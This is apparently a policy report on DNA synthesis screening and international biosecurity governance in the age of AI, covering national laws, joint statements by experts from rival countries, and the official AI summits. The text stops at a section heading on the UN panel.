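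The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit in Geneva, tries to get companies that don't screen DNA orders to start. Its Common Mechanism is free, open-source screening software that suppliers can run on their own computers. Chinese companies and experts have worked with IBBIS. AEI's *Competitive Compliance* (2026) lists two other free tools, SecureDNA and SeqScreen Nano, along with several commercial ones, and attributes the spread of screening partly to their low cost.

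The nearest thing to a common written rule is ISO 20688-2, a 2024 standard from the International Organization for Standardization. It sets requirements, including biosecurity screening, for making and checking synthetic genes and longer pieces of DNA. The national standards bodies of the United States, China and Russia all belong to ISO, so none of them would have to join a new organisation to use it. The standard is voluntary unless a buyer requires it in a contract or a government writes it into law, and ISO does not inspect or certify anyone.

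### What the 80% and 34% figures measure

ChinaTalk reports that firms with roughly 80% of the world's synthesis capacity already screen voluntarily. The figure comes from the IGSC, an industry group that has estimated its members' share of commercial gene-synthesis capacity at about 80% since its early years. This is the group's own estimate, and the industry has changed a great deal since 2009.

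Capacity means how much DNA the companies can make. A few large companies account for most of the production, so the share of suppliers that screen could be lower than 80%. The share of dangerous orders that would be checked could also be lower, since an attacker can look for one of the small suppliers in the remaining 20%. The estimate is for gene synthesis, so it may not describe companies that sell only shorter pieces of DNA.

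The origin of the other common figure, that China has about 34% of the world's DNA synthesis providers, is less clear. ChinaTalk uses it as a share of providers, so GenScript counts the same as a firm with a dozen employees.

One figure therefore shouldn't be subtracted from the other. China could have a third of the suppliers but far more or far less than a third of the capacity, and much of its capacity may belong to IGSC members and so already be counted in the 80%. A negotiator would most need to know how many Chinese suppliers don't screen, and neither figure shows that.

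### National laws in late 2026

Governments have moved towards mandatory screening at different speeds, and the United States has gone furthest in practice without passing a general law.

| Place | Measure | Who has to comply | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening | Recipients of federal life-science funding, and suppliers that want to sell to them | Issued on 5 November 2026, in full force from October 2027 |
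| United States | Senate bill S.3741 | Suppliers selling to US customers | Pending |
| United States | House bill H.R. 10197 | Suppliers in interstate and foreign commerce | Pending |
| European Union | Biotech Act | Suppliers of sensitive biotechnology products in the EU | Proposal |
| United Kingdom | Screening guidance of October 2024 | Nobody, as it is voluntary | Published guidance |
| China | Biosecurity Law | Buyers of listed equipment and biological agents, among others | In force, with no national system for screening orders |

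#### The American policy

As a condition of federal life-science funding, the White House's 2024 framework required scientists to buy synthetic DNA, and the machines that make it, only from suppliers that followed its screening rules, according to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. On 5 May 2025 President Trump ordered the government to revise or replace the framework.

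The replacement came 15 months late, and meanwhile suppliers had reason to wonder which rules applied. ChinaTalk describes the framework as scrapped in 2025, but Ram (2026), in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook*, treated one of its deadlines as binding in October 2026 and warned that the government had still not issued the guidance suppliers needed to meet it.

The new policy appeared on 5 November 2026. According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, scientists with federal life-science funding must buy from certified suppliers. The suppliers must use screening software verified by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), check their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. NIST will also maintain the list of sequences of concern and test the screening systems by trying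 to deceive them. A scientist who breaks the rules can lose funding immediately and for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution.

Verified screening is much stronger than a promise by suppliers to check themselves. 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, relays the reactions *Science* collected from American biosecurity specialists. Drew Endy of Stanford University called the change from voluntary to verified screening real progress. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology also welcomed it, but criticised some vague wording and the policy's restriction to federally funded researchers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University noted that the policy applies only in the United States.

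Privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals can still buy from a supplier that doesn't screen orders. Some suppliers sell to both publicly and privately funded buyers and may find it simpler to screen every order, but the policy doesn't require them to. A future president could also rewrite the policy, which would be harder if it were a law.

#### The bills in Congress

U.S. Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (S.3741) on 29 January 2026. It would direct the Secretary of Commerce to require DNA suppliers to screen orders and customers. Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* adds that NIST would run a "sandbox" where companies and officials could test biosecurity tools. The government would also have to review its existing biosecurity powers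 and begin closing the gaps.

The bill would cover all suppliers that sell to American customers, including privately funded ones, according to the Washington Examiner's *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech*. Suppliers would face audits and adversarial tests. PolicyRisk's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* puts the maximum civil penalties at $500,000 for individuals and $750,000 for organisations.

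Members of the House introduced H.R. 10197 on 31 August 2026, and it went to the Energy and Commerce Committee, as PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197* records. An older House bill, H.R. 3029, is much weaker. The House Science Committee's *H.R. 3029, the Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act* says it would strengthen biosecurity "without regulation" by supporting voluntary standards. The U.S. House of Representatives' *H.R. 3029* (July 2026) shows that House leaders prepared an amended version for a vote under a fast procedure that needs a two-thirds majority.

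NTI wants Congress to combine S.3741 and H.R. 10197 into one law early in its next term, which begins in January 2027. Bills not passed by then lapse, so their sponsors would have to reintroduce them. NTI's preferred law would cover sales to foreign as well as American customers, which would stop American suppliers from applying lower standards to exports.

#### Europe and China

The European Commission proposed its Biotech Act in December 2025. The biosecurity part would require suppliers of sensitive synthetic DNA and of synthesis machines to check orders and customers. The European Parliament and the member governments can still change the text, and they must agree on it before it binds any supplier. If they keep the screening duties, the EU could have a general legal requirement while American rules still depend on who funds the buyer.

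Britain's 2024 guidance describes what good screening involves for suppliers and users, but they don't have to follow it. The British government has so far focused more on funding its AI Biosecurity Lab and AI Security Institute than on giving screening legal force.

China's Biosecurity Law, which took effect in April 2021, could support mandatory screening, although it does not explicitly mention it. Article 39 requires buyers to register purchases of listed equipment and special biological agents so that officials can trace them, and it forbids individuals to buy or own listed items. Officials could plausibly add synthesis machines or certain kinds of synthetic DNA to the list, but requiring suppliers to screen every order would take more detailed rules. According to ChinaTalk, China might find customer checks easier than other countries do because its authorities already verify the identity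 of most of the population. That would help much less with foreign customers.

#### Spreading the rule through trade

Screening could also spread without a treaty. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) notes that American conditions for market access may give suppliers elsewhere an economic reason to screen. A supplier in Singapore or Germany that wants American customers would have to meet the American standard, and once it has the software and staff, screening its other orders costs little more. Hopkins recommends aligning the American rules with ISO standards, which could let a supplier satisfy several governments with one system.

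This incentive does not affect companies that sell only at home or to neighbouring countries. It also disappears for any Chinese supplier that the United States shuts out of its market for other reasons. Trade pressure is therefore more likely to work on large exporters, many of which already screen, than on the small local suppliers that don't.

### What screening cannot catch

The simplest gap is a supplier that doesn't screen, and the surest way to close it is a law in that supplier's country. Customers who split an order among several suppliers are harder to deal with, because each supplier sees only part of the order. S.3741 would have suppliers support ways to detect split orders while protecting customers' privacy. Doing this internationally would mean comparing orders across borders, but companies guard their customers' designs as trade secrets. Governments may also object to a foreign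 system that reveals what their scientists are making.

Benchtop synthesisers let a laboratory make DNA without ordering it. The Federal Register (2023) already described them as increasingly common when the US government revised its screening guidance. Under the November 2026 policy, a machine must not run any job that a verified screener has not authorised, apart from limited offline use under conditions set by NIST. The rule covers only new machines. 王 reports that the government encourages manufacturers to offer trade-ins or buy back old ones but does not require it. Existing machines without such controls could therefore stay in use for years.

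ChinaTalk argues that benchtop machines are still far from printing a pathogen on demand, and that cost and limits on sequence length keep most customers with commercial suppliers. If so, governments have some time to act before the machines improve. There are fewer manufacturers than laboratories using their machines, so a rule for manufacturers would be easier to enforce than one for users. Australia Group members already control exports of some software for such machines and could make built-in screening a condition of an export licence. Manufacturers in countries outside the group could still sell machines without screening.

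AI creates a different problem, because a design may be dangerous without resembling anything on a list. *AIxBio Horizon Scan* (Teran, 2026) reports concerns that S.3741 relies too heavily on matching sequences, and that AI tools could soon produce working biological agents that don't match existing lists. The proposed remedy is function-based screening, which tries to predict what a sequence would do in a living cell.

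Predicting function is much harder than finding a match. Proteins with similar functions can have quite different sequences, and a small change can make a dangerous protein harmless. A system set to catch anything suspicious would hold up many useful orders. If a supplier with 100,000 orders a year switched from a test that flags 1% of them to a broader one that flags 3%, its staff would have to examine 3,000 cases instead of 1,000, most of them from ordinary laboratories. Function-based screening therefore works better as a supplement to list matching than as a replacement, at least until its predictions improve.

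People can also make dangerous organisms without buying synthetic genes, since, as Gronvall notes, scientists have many other ways to alter DNA. She wants more money for vaccines and for preparing hospitals, which would help whatever the source of an outbreak. Screening also mainly defends against individuals and small groups, because a government can make its own DNA.

### Who pays for updates

A 2025 study in *Science* found a gap in the software that suppliers use to screen DNA orders, and vendors patched it before the study was published. This shows that researchers and companies can work together to fix a weakness quickly. It also means that software can pass a test one year and fail it the next, so any international rule has to specify who will keep testing and updating the software.

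Commercial vendors charge suppliers for screening, and suppliers can pass the cost on to their customers. SecureDNA and IBBIS give their tools away, so they need donors or public funders. In the United States, NIST will write standards and test screeners, but NTI notes that its duties are "subject to the availability of funding". Endy told *Science* that NIST has a lot to do in a short time and may not get the money. If it doesn't, suppliers could still be waiting for tests and guidance when the policy comes fully into force.

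Screening costs money even when the software is free, because it takes paid staff. The Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable* points out that somebody still has to connect the tool to the ordering system, examine flagged orders, protect clients' secrets and keep records that an auditor can read. The European Commission acknowledges in its analysis for the Biotech Act that these costs put careful suppliers at a disadvantage. ChinaTalk expects AI to make customer checks cheaper, which would reduce the disadvantage but not remove it.

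When the operator of a hosted screening service such as SecureDNA updates its database, every user gets the update at once, wherever they are. With software that runs on a supplier's own computers, somebody has to install each new version, and a small company may put this off. Hosted services therefore seem better suited to a worldwide rule, but they make suppliers depend on a foreign operator and an internet connection. A Chinese company might prefer local software to avoid sending its orders abroad, just as an American company would hesitate to send its orders to Beijing.

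Governments would also have to decide who maintains the list of sequences of concern. A fully public list would help honest suppliers but might inform people with bad intentions. China and Russia are unlikely to adopt a master list kept by NIST. A more realistic arrangement would let each country run its own list and tools, but require these to pass a common set of tests that is renewed regularly. An expired test result would count as a failure, so suppliers would have to install updates to stay certified.

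### Whether India could supply low-cost screening

The Hindustan Times article proposes that India offer this upkeep as an affordable service to laboratories at home and across the Global South. The model is India's digital public infrastructure, the shared identity and payment systems it built as cheap public services. An Indian body would help small suppliers run open-source screening tools, arrange outside checks, and give laboratories someone to call when an order is on hold.

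Each assessment would expire after a set period, and buyers could check whether a supplier's accreditation was still valid. Separate agencies would help suppliers and grade them. Suppliers would have to publish their review times and allow appeals against mistaken holds. The scheme would start with government-funded research, with public laboratories buying only from suppliers that meet a published standard.

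India has a large pharmaceutical industry that is used to foreign inspectors. It is also a developing country that belongs to the Australia Group, so it can speak to both sides of the argument over technology transfers. Countries that see screening as another barrier put up by rich states might accept it more readily from India, especially if it comes with free help. The article suggests that India take three proposals to the BWC's 2027 Review Conference: a common minimum standard, help for developing countries to meet it, and mutual recognition of trusted assessments.

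The article acknowledges that the comparison with payments is imperfect, because a domestic payment system needs only one regulator's approval, while a screening certificate is worth little unless buyers and regulators abroad accept it. India would also have to fix its own rules first. It has regulated genetic engineering since 1989, but its requirements for checking DNA orders and buyers may be too vague to audit. Skilled reviewers have to be paid every year, so a service that is cheap for users needs a lasting subsidy from India or other governments. For richer countries, the subsidy could be worth paying for because it would fund checks in places where their own laws have no force.

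### The estimate of £3.50 saved for each £1

ChinaTalk cites a calculation by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience that every £1 spent on screening in the UK returns £3.50 in averted losses. Those losses might never have happened even without screening, so the result depends on assumptions that nobody can measure directly: the yearly chance that someone would cause an outbreak with ordered DNA, the damage it would do, and the share of such attempts that screening would stop. The costs include software, staff and delays to honest customers.

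The return on screening depends heavily on how much it lowers the chance of an outbreak and how much the outbreak would cost. Suppose, using invented numbers, that screening costs Britain £10 million a year and an outbreak would cost £100 billion. To return £3.50 for each £1, screening would have to avert £35 million a year in expected losses, which means lowering the annual chance of that outbreak by 0.035 percentage points, or about one in 2,900. If it lowered the chance by only a tenth as much, each £1 would return 35 pence and screening would cost more than it saved. If it lowered the chance by the full 0.035 points and the outbreak would cost £1 trillion, each £1 would return £35.

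The British estimate leaves a useful but modest margin, since the expected benefit could fall to less than a third of what the analysts assumed before screening stopped paying for itself. The estimate also understates screening's value to the world because it leaves out the people abroad whom British screening protects. But Britain gets less from its own rule if an attacker can order from foreign suppliers that don't screen, so each country's return rises as others join.

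## What have experts from rival countries agreed on?

Scientists and research organisations issued six main texts on the misuse of biology between 2021 and 2026, five of them with signatories or drafters from both the United States and China. One of these five also has endorsers from Russia and India. The later texts recommend specific government measures, such as mandatory screening of DNA orders, but their signatories cannot commit any government to adopt them.

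### What unofficial talks can do

Track II dialogue lets experts explore ideas that a diplomat could not raise without instructions. An American can propose a rule and hear why a Chinese colleague objects, without either government having to accept or reject the proposal. The talks also help clarify terms, since Chinese commonly uses one term for both biosafety and biosecurity. More than 20 American and Chinese experts spent part of one round defining key terms and comparing ways to govern dual-use research, according to NTI, which ran the talks with the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association (CACDA).

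The Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing have held an unofficial dialogue on AI and national security since 2019. MacCarthy and Schonander credit it with helping to prepare for a meeting between the US and Chinese governments in Geneva in May 2024, which focused on military uses of AI.

Track II participants cannot pass a law, inspect a laboratory or make a company comply. Most also already favour cooperation, so their agreement can make their governments' positions look closer than they are.

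### The early texts, written mainly for scientists

The Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines of 2021 began as a model code of conduct for biologists, which scholars at Tianjin University wrote and China and Pakistan presented to BWC members. The university then reworked it with the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and the InterAcademy Partnership, a worldwide network of science academies. They stayed in close contact with the US State Department and the Chinese Foreign Ministry, according to the InterAcademy Partnership (2022). The Johns Hopkins center's *International Guidelines for Biosecurity Ethics* records that more than 20 people from 15 countries contributed at two online workshops and that a State Department office supported the project. The InterAcademy Partnership endorsed the final guidelines.

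China and Pakistan's *The Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines for Codes of Conduct for Scientists* (2022) sets out ten principles for anyone whose work involves biological science, including funders and managers. Under these principles, scientists should consider biosecurity at every stage of their research, institutions should set up oversight, and journals should weigh the benefits of publishing a result against the possible harm. The drafters encourage governments to put elements of the guidelines into national rules, but each government can choose which ones. The guidelines do not mention AI or DNA orders, and breaking them has no consequences.

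In 2024 protein designers wrote commitments for their own field, and more than 170 scientists who lead research teams signed them after a meeting at the University of Washington's Institute for Protein Design. Signatories must report worrying research practices and buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders, according to the institute's *Responsible AI in Protein Science*. GeekWire reports that signatories should also review the safety and security of new models before release. They want research to stay open and would limit access only when an AI system presents a serious, identified and unresolved risk, according to UW Newsroom's *Protein designers join call for responsible AI development*.

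Under these promises, researchers have to do much more than governments. The purchasing rule sends business to careful suppliers without waiting for a law, but it doesn't bind a laboratory whose head hasn't signed. A follow-up workshop in January 2025 recommended improving how DNA screening handles AI designs, among other actions listed in *Responsible Biodesign Workshop*.

The AIxBio Global Forum, an international group that NTI convenes, published a broader warning, the *Statement on Biosecurity Risks*, in July 2025. In it, 43 people agree that AI could make biological attacks easier, make them worse and weaken existing defences. Four of them work at Chinese organisations, and others work in India, Nigeria and the United States. None lists a Russian affiliation. They ask governments, companies and scientists, in very general terms, to work together on "governance mechanisms, technical guardrails,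 and other approaches".

NTI separately published more specific recommendations in its own name. *International Experts Urge Collective Action to Address Emerging AIxBio Risks* recommends that governments fund research on safeguards, then spread the ones that work through guidelines, regulations and financial incentives. The signatories' agreement on the danger therefore doesn't show that they agreed on how to reduce it.

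### The later texts, written for governments

#### The INHR recommendations of December 2025

INHR, a US-registered organisation with a branch in Geneva, runs a dialogue with the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. The dialogue's members come from 13 countries, including the United States, China, Russia and India, and mainly discuss military AI. In May 2024 they set up a working group on AI and biology, which later met in Geneva and Shanghai. The center's experts helped with the drafting, but its policy is not to endorse such documents.

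INHR's *Recommendations to Governments on Mitigating AIxBio Risks* (2025) contains 20 points. Fourteen organisations endorsed it, including Tianjin University's biosafety centre, St Petersburg State University, the United Services Institution of India and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. Working group members took part in their individual capacities, and the recommendations do not necessarily reflect every member's views.

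The points most relevant to international controls are:

- **Testing:** governments should make safety evaluations routine for the most serious risks, and be able to run their own tests of both general-purpose models and biological design tools.
- **Open models:** they should consider when to limit access to the weights, code or training data of models with dangerous capabilities.
- **DNA orders:** they should establish screening policies for suppliers, customers and makers of benchtop machines.
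- **The BWC:** they should consider creating a mechanism to give its members scientific advice on AI and other new technology, which the treaty lacks.
- **Contact points:** each country should name one institution to deal with other governments on the safety and security of AI in biology.

The contact points are a modest idea, but with them a British testing body that found a Chinese model giving dangerous help would know whom to call in Beijing. The recommendation on open models is politically more surprising, because Chinese organisations endorsed it even though China's AI industry relies heavily on open release. However, governments are only asked to consider limits on open models.

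#### The American and Chinese statement of February 2026

NTI and CACDA issued a shorter text after a Track II meeting in Beijing in November 2025. Only the two co-chairs, Dai Huaicheng (CACDA's secretary-general) and Jaime Yassif (then a vice president at NTI), signed it. NTI describes the other participants as American and Chinese experts from universities, industry and non-governmental organisations.

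NTI and CACDA's *Joint Statement on Shared Priorities for Strengthened Biosecurity and Responsible AI-Biotechnology Innovation* (2026) makes seven requests. The firmest is for mandatory screening of DNA orders and customers, but it says the requirements should be "aligned with respective domestic laws and practices", so the two countries could adopt quite different rules. It also asks governments to cooperate against misuse by non-state actors and to support experts in writing joint standards for overseeing dual-use research.

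The co-chairs also agree that nobody should ever create mirror life, meaning hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in natural life, and they want national and international frameworks to guard against it. Some scientists fear that immune systems would fail to recognise these organisms. Their position is the closest any of the six texts comes to calling for a complete ban on a type of research. It may be easier to agree on because no country has a mirror-life industry to protect.

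The statement asks for technical safeguards on AI in biology, but it doesn't specify tests of models, discuss open weights, or mention the Biological Weapons Convention.

#### The London statement of April 2026

The International Dialogues on AI Safety are meetings of leading AI scientists that began in October 2023. Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, Stuart Russell and Ya-Qin Zhang, who work in Canada, China and the United States, founded them. The Safe AI Forum and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative organised the fifth meeting, at the Royal Society in London on 17–19 April 2026. The scientists and governance experts who attended wrote and signed the statement.

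*Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (Tsinghua AIR, 2026), published in English and Chinese, covers cyberattacks and biological misuse. It gives the United States and China a particular responsibility for coordination. It calls on the leading AI countries to build their own capacity to test whether models help experts or beginners cause biological harm. Authorities would get early access to the most worrying systems under a tiered scheme modelled on laboratory biosafety levels, so that developers would not make every important decision alone.

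The signatories call comprehensive, mandatory screening of DNA orders "an immediate priority". They also want developers of open-weight models to filter dangerous biological knowledge out of training data. Until other defences improve, they want only vetted users to have access to the most dangerous capabilities and datasets.

The signatories demand more on cyberattacks. They want governments and developers to agree on thresholds that trigger testing and delay a release, and to put these into "a legal compact rather than voluntary commitments alone". They include no equivalent for biology, which they say is following the same pattern more slowly. Their claim that lower-level biological capabilities are coming within reach of non-experts needs care, because Hong and colleagues found little sign that chatbots helped beginners finish the core laboratory tasks. Later in the statement, the signatories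 write more cautiously that models can help non-experts with some steps.

| Text | Countries of endorsers or drafters | Main demands |
|---|---|---|
| Tianjin guidelines, 2021 | Drafters in China and the United States, with an international academy network; China, Pakistan and Brazil later backed the text | Voluntary codes of conduct, training, oversight by institutions |
| Protein designers' commitments, 2024 | International, organised from the United States | Safety reviews of new models; buying DNA only from suppliers that screen |
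| AIxBio Global Forum statement, July 2025 | China, India, Nigeria, the United States and others | Cooperation on safeguards and governance, without specific rules |
| INHR recommendations, December 2025 | China, Guinea, India, Poland, Russia, Singapore, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the United States | Model testing, DNA screening policies, scientific advice for the BWC, contact points |
| NTI and CACDA statement, February 2026 | China and the United States | Mandatory DNA and customer screening, joint research standards, frameworks against mirror life |
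| London AI safety statement, April 2026 | Founders work in Canada, China and the United States | National testing capacity, vetted access, data filtering, mandatory DNA screening |

### What the texts share

The three latest texts all call for preventing misuse by non-state actors, assessing the risks from AI, and screening DNA orders. They agree only loosely on assessment. INHR's endorsers and the London signatories want governments to test models, while NTI and CACDA ask only for joint efforts to assess biological risks. Only the 2026 texts explicitly call for mandatory screening.

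Misuse by non-state actors is the easiest subject for rival countries to discuss. The US and Chinese governments both fear terrorists and criminals, and can act against them without accusing each other. Screening DNA orders serves the same purpose, since it mainly stops people who can't make their own DNA.

The six texts are not fully independent, because some of the same people and institutions supported more than one of them. Tianjin University and Johns Hopkins helped to write the first, people from both signed the AIxBio Global Forum statement, and both institutions endorsed INHR's recommendations. Bengio and Yao signed the Forum's statement nine months before the London meeting. Yassif also signed it and later co-signed the text with CACDA. This overlap helps experts build on earlier work and probably explains why the demands have become more specific. But it also means that the repeated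 agreement comes from a fairly small group and may not extend to military officials or to scientists who oppose restrictions.

### What the texts leave out

None of the texts proposes a way to deal with a government that secretly develops biological weapons. The INHR recommendations come closest, by asking states to reaffirm the norm against such weapons. A text that addressed any of the accusations the United States exchanges with Russia and China would have lost some of its signatories. Omitting those accusations made agreement possible, but it meant that the texts did not cover the actors with the most money, staff and laboratories.

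None of the texts includes verification measures either, such as letting one country inspect another's laboratories or place test orders with its DNA suppliers. INHR's endorsers suggest only that governments hold talks to "investigate" possible international agreements.

Even the call for mandatory screening is far from a verifiable rule. According to ChinaTalk, a shared American and Chinese standard would have to specify which orders to screen, above what length, which sequences should trigger a review, and what suppliers must find out about customers. The two governments would also need a measure of progress. They could report the share of suppliers that have passed an outside check, but a large number of tiny firms would distort that figure. The share of orders screened would be more accurate, but many companies don't want to reveal their order data.

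The 20 points also lack penalties. INHR's endorsers ask governments to consider "appropriate consequences" when tests find a dangerous capability, and to consider mandates where competition stops companies from acting voluntarily. They don't specify a fine, a ban or an authority to impose one, so a government could formally adopt all 20 points and change very little.

### Whether any government has acted on them

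The Tianjin guidelines are the clearest case of governments formally taking up one of the texts. In April 2022 China and Pakistan, with Brazil as co-sponsor, told BWC members that they "fully subscribe" to the guidelines and asked that year's Review Conference to endorse them. The proposal also asked members to share their experience of spreading the guidelines and to report back to the following Review Conference, which would at least have shown who was using them.

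The conference did neither. Endorsement had broad support, but CBW Events reports that negotiators removed it to try to reach consensus. *What's Next?* (2023), from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), lists the guidelines among several proposals the conference abandoned. They met opposition again in August 2026, when the United States proposed deleting them from the working group's report. Earlier wording would have endorsed them, and Iran wanted members only to "take note", according to CBW Events.

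American support for the guidelines faded even though the State Department had supported the project that produced them. This may have happened because the guidelines had become identified with Beijing. Amber Wang reported in the South China Morning Post that a senior Chinese diplomat presented them in Geneva in 2021, as China sought a bigger role in biosecurity and argued with Washington over the origins of Covid-19. If that is why American support faded, a text can lose one government's support because a rival government promotes it too actively.

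The Tianjin guidelines have had some influence outside the BWC. The Global Health Security Agenda, an international partnership on disease threats, links to them in the references of its *Statement on Importance of Biosafety and Biosecurity* (2024). INHR also cites them as a useful precedent in its recommendations. Neither citation shows that a government changed a rule. The InterAcademy Partnership attributes the success of the Hague Ethical Guidelines for chemists partly to support from the organisation that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention. The BWC has no such organisation to support the Tianjin guidelines.

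American policy on DNA orders is closer to what the experts requested, but it is hard to give them the credit because the United States had already made screening a condition of federal research funding in 2024, before the three latest texts existed. Its stronger policy of November 2026 still doesn't cover all customers, which the London signatories' call for comprehensive screening would require. An open letter to Congress from American AI companies and DNA suppliers in June 2026 is at least as plausible an influence on that policy as the experts' texts. China still has no national screening system.

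INHR's request for a scientific mechanism in the BWC has a similar problem. Members had already decided in 2022 to work towards one, three years before INHR published its recommendations, so the idea did not come from the experts, though their support may help keep it under discussion.

The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, has since described official plans that overlap with the experts' proposals. In September 2026 he said that talks with China could cover the spread of biological weapons capabilities to non-state actors, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. In November he said he expected the two countries to share good practice on testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) by Sputnik, a Russian state news agency. The two governments have not yet adopted shared rules on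 these subjects.

The evidence suggests that experts can prepare wording and keep contacts open for governments that later decide to act, but it doesn't show that the experts' agreement causes that decision. Matt Sheehan, a specialist on Chinese AI policy quoted in ChinaTalk, expects the most important measures to be domestic ones that each country adopts regardless of what the other promises. If he is right, the experts' texts are most useful as drafts for national laws.

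Some of the work can also go ahead without governments. NTI and Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, have launched a working group for people who test the biological capabilities of AI models in China, the European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States. If the group can agree on how to run and interpret these tests, officials in those places would have comparable results to discuss, though they would still have to decide what to do about a model that failed.

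### Whether the experts can speak freely

Sceptics object that Chinese and Russian participants can't contradict their governments, so their signatures are weak evidence of what they believe. The Chinese state has had ties to some of this work, and its Foreign Ministry sponsored the event at which Tianjin University promoted the guidelines during the 2022 Review Conference. A scholar at St Petersburg State University would take a serious personal risk by signing a text that accused Russia of having a weapons programme. The lack of any mention of state programmes is therefore poor evidence that the experts consider them unimportant.

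But an expert's ties to a government can also make their signature more informative about that government's views. If Chinese experts avoid positions that Beijing dislikes, then CACDA's public call for mandatory screening suggests that Beijing at least tolerates the idea. An independent American professor's signature provides no such evidence about Washington's views. Still, Beijing can tolerate the idea without deciding to adopt it, and a government may let its experts support a measure it never intends to fund.

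Too few Russian organisations took part to support even that inference. One Russian university endorsed INHR's text, and no Russian organisation appears on the AIxBio Global Forum's list or in the statement by NTI and CACDA. The endorsement shows that at least one Russian institution could accept the same language on model testing and DNA screening as American institutions. It is very little evidence of the views of the Russian government, which has its own proposals in Geneva.

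American experts can criticise their government openly, but they can't bind it either. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the limited results of the September 2026 summit may already be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow, according to VOA. He still sees some value in dialogue to help both governments understand the risks and build confidence. Because of these limits, a narrow request with a named official responsible for it, such as INHR's contact points, is more promising for the experts than another general statement of concern.

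## Which governments take part in official talks, and which stay out?

Unlike unofficial experts, governments can commit their countries, but their official forums on AI have produced only general language on biology. The major states that stay out also vary by forum. Russia signed none of the first three AI summit statements, China did not sign in Seoul, and the United States refused to sign in Paris and later voted against a UN scientific panel.

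| Forum | Who took part | Who stayed out or refused | What it covers on biology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley declaration, November 2023 | 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the EU | Russia | Names biotechnology as an area of particular concern |
| Seoul ministerial statement, May 2024 | 27 countries, including the United States, and the EU | China attended but did not sign; Russia | Warns that AI could help non-state actors obtain biological weapons |
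| Paris statement, February 2025 | About 60 countries, including China | The United States and Britain attended but did not sign; Russia | Nothing specific |
| New Delhi declaration, February 2026 | 88 countries and organisations at first count | The United States, China and Britain all signed | Nothing specific |
| Network of AI institutes, since November 2024 | Nine countries, including the United States, and the EU at its launch | China and Russia | Some members test models for biological risk |
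| UN scientific panel, appointed February 2026 | 117 states voted for it, including China and Russia | The United States and Paraguay voted against | Non-military AI only |
| World AI Cooperation Organization, July 2026 | 29 states, including China and Russia | The United States | General cooperation on AI |
| Pax Silica, since December 2025 | The United States and its partners | China and Russia | Supply chains, not biology |

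### The AI summits

Britain held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. It invited China, despite objections from some British politicians, but not Russia. The summit's declaration warns that the most advanced AI models could cause serious or even catastrophic harm, and it singles out cybersecurity and biotechnology. It imposes no obligations, which helps explain why the United States and China could both sign it.

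The Seoul summit in May 2024 went further on biology. Ministers recognised that a model could pose a severe risk if it meaningfully helped non-state actors develop or use biological weapons. They referred to the Biological Weapons Convention and Resolution 1540 and planned to work on thresholds at which a model's risks would become severe. China took part in the ministers' session but did not sign their statement, and no official explanation was widely reported.

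The Chinese company Zhipu AI was among 16 developers that agreed in Seoul to publish safety frameworks and to set limits beyond which they would not develop or release a model. Like the Chinese members of the DNA suppliers' consortium, it accepted a commitment that its government had not made. However, the companies wrote their own limits, and no government could penalise them for ignoring those limits.

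France widened the agenda of the Paris summit in February 2025 to cover jobs, energy use and access to AI in poorer countries. China and India signed the summit's statement, while the United States and Britain refused. The statement contains no thresholds for severe risks and doesn't mention biological weapons, so a British or American signature would have added little to biosecurity, but the refusals showed how far the summits had moved from their original subject.

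The United States, China and Britain all signed the declaration at India's summit in February 2026. The declaration is voluntary and concentrates on economic growth, access and development. At the summit, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said "We totally reject global governance of AI." The American government evidently saw no conflict between his position and the declaration, which indicates how little the text requires.

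A separate series of meetings deals with military AI. In September 2024 about 60 countries, including the United States, endorsed a document in Seoul that calls for keeping AI from contributing to the spread of weapons of mass destruction, by states as well as by terrorists. The document therefore covers government weapons programmes, unlike the statement from the Seoul AI summit. China sent a delegation but did not endorse the document. Neither the United States nor China signed the text produced at the next meeting, in Spain in February 2026.

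### The network of AI institutes

Several governments have created public bodies to test advanced AI models. In November 2024 they launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco, with members from Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. In December 2025 the network changed its name to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The British and American institutes had already dropped "Safety" from their names.

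The network helps its members agree on how to run a test and interpret its results, but this does not give it power to delay a model's release. The British and American institutes included biology when they jointly tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release in 2024. The network's early joint exercises covered other subjects, including performance in different languages, fraud and cybersecurity.

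China is outside the network, although Chinese institutions set up a counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association, in early 2025. So if an American evaluation finds that a Chinese model gives dangerous biological help, Beijing receives the finding as an accusation from a competitor, and there is no shared test to settle the disagreement. The working group that NTI and Concordia AI launched could provide a shared test, but only unofficially.

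### The United Nations panel and dialogue

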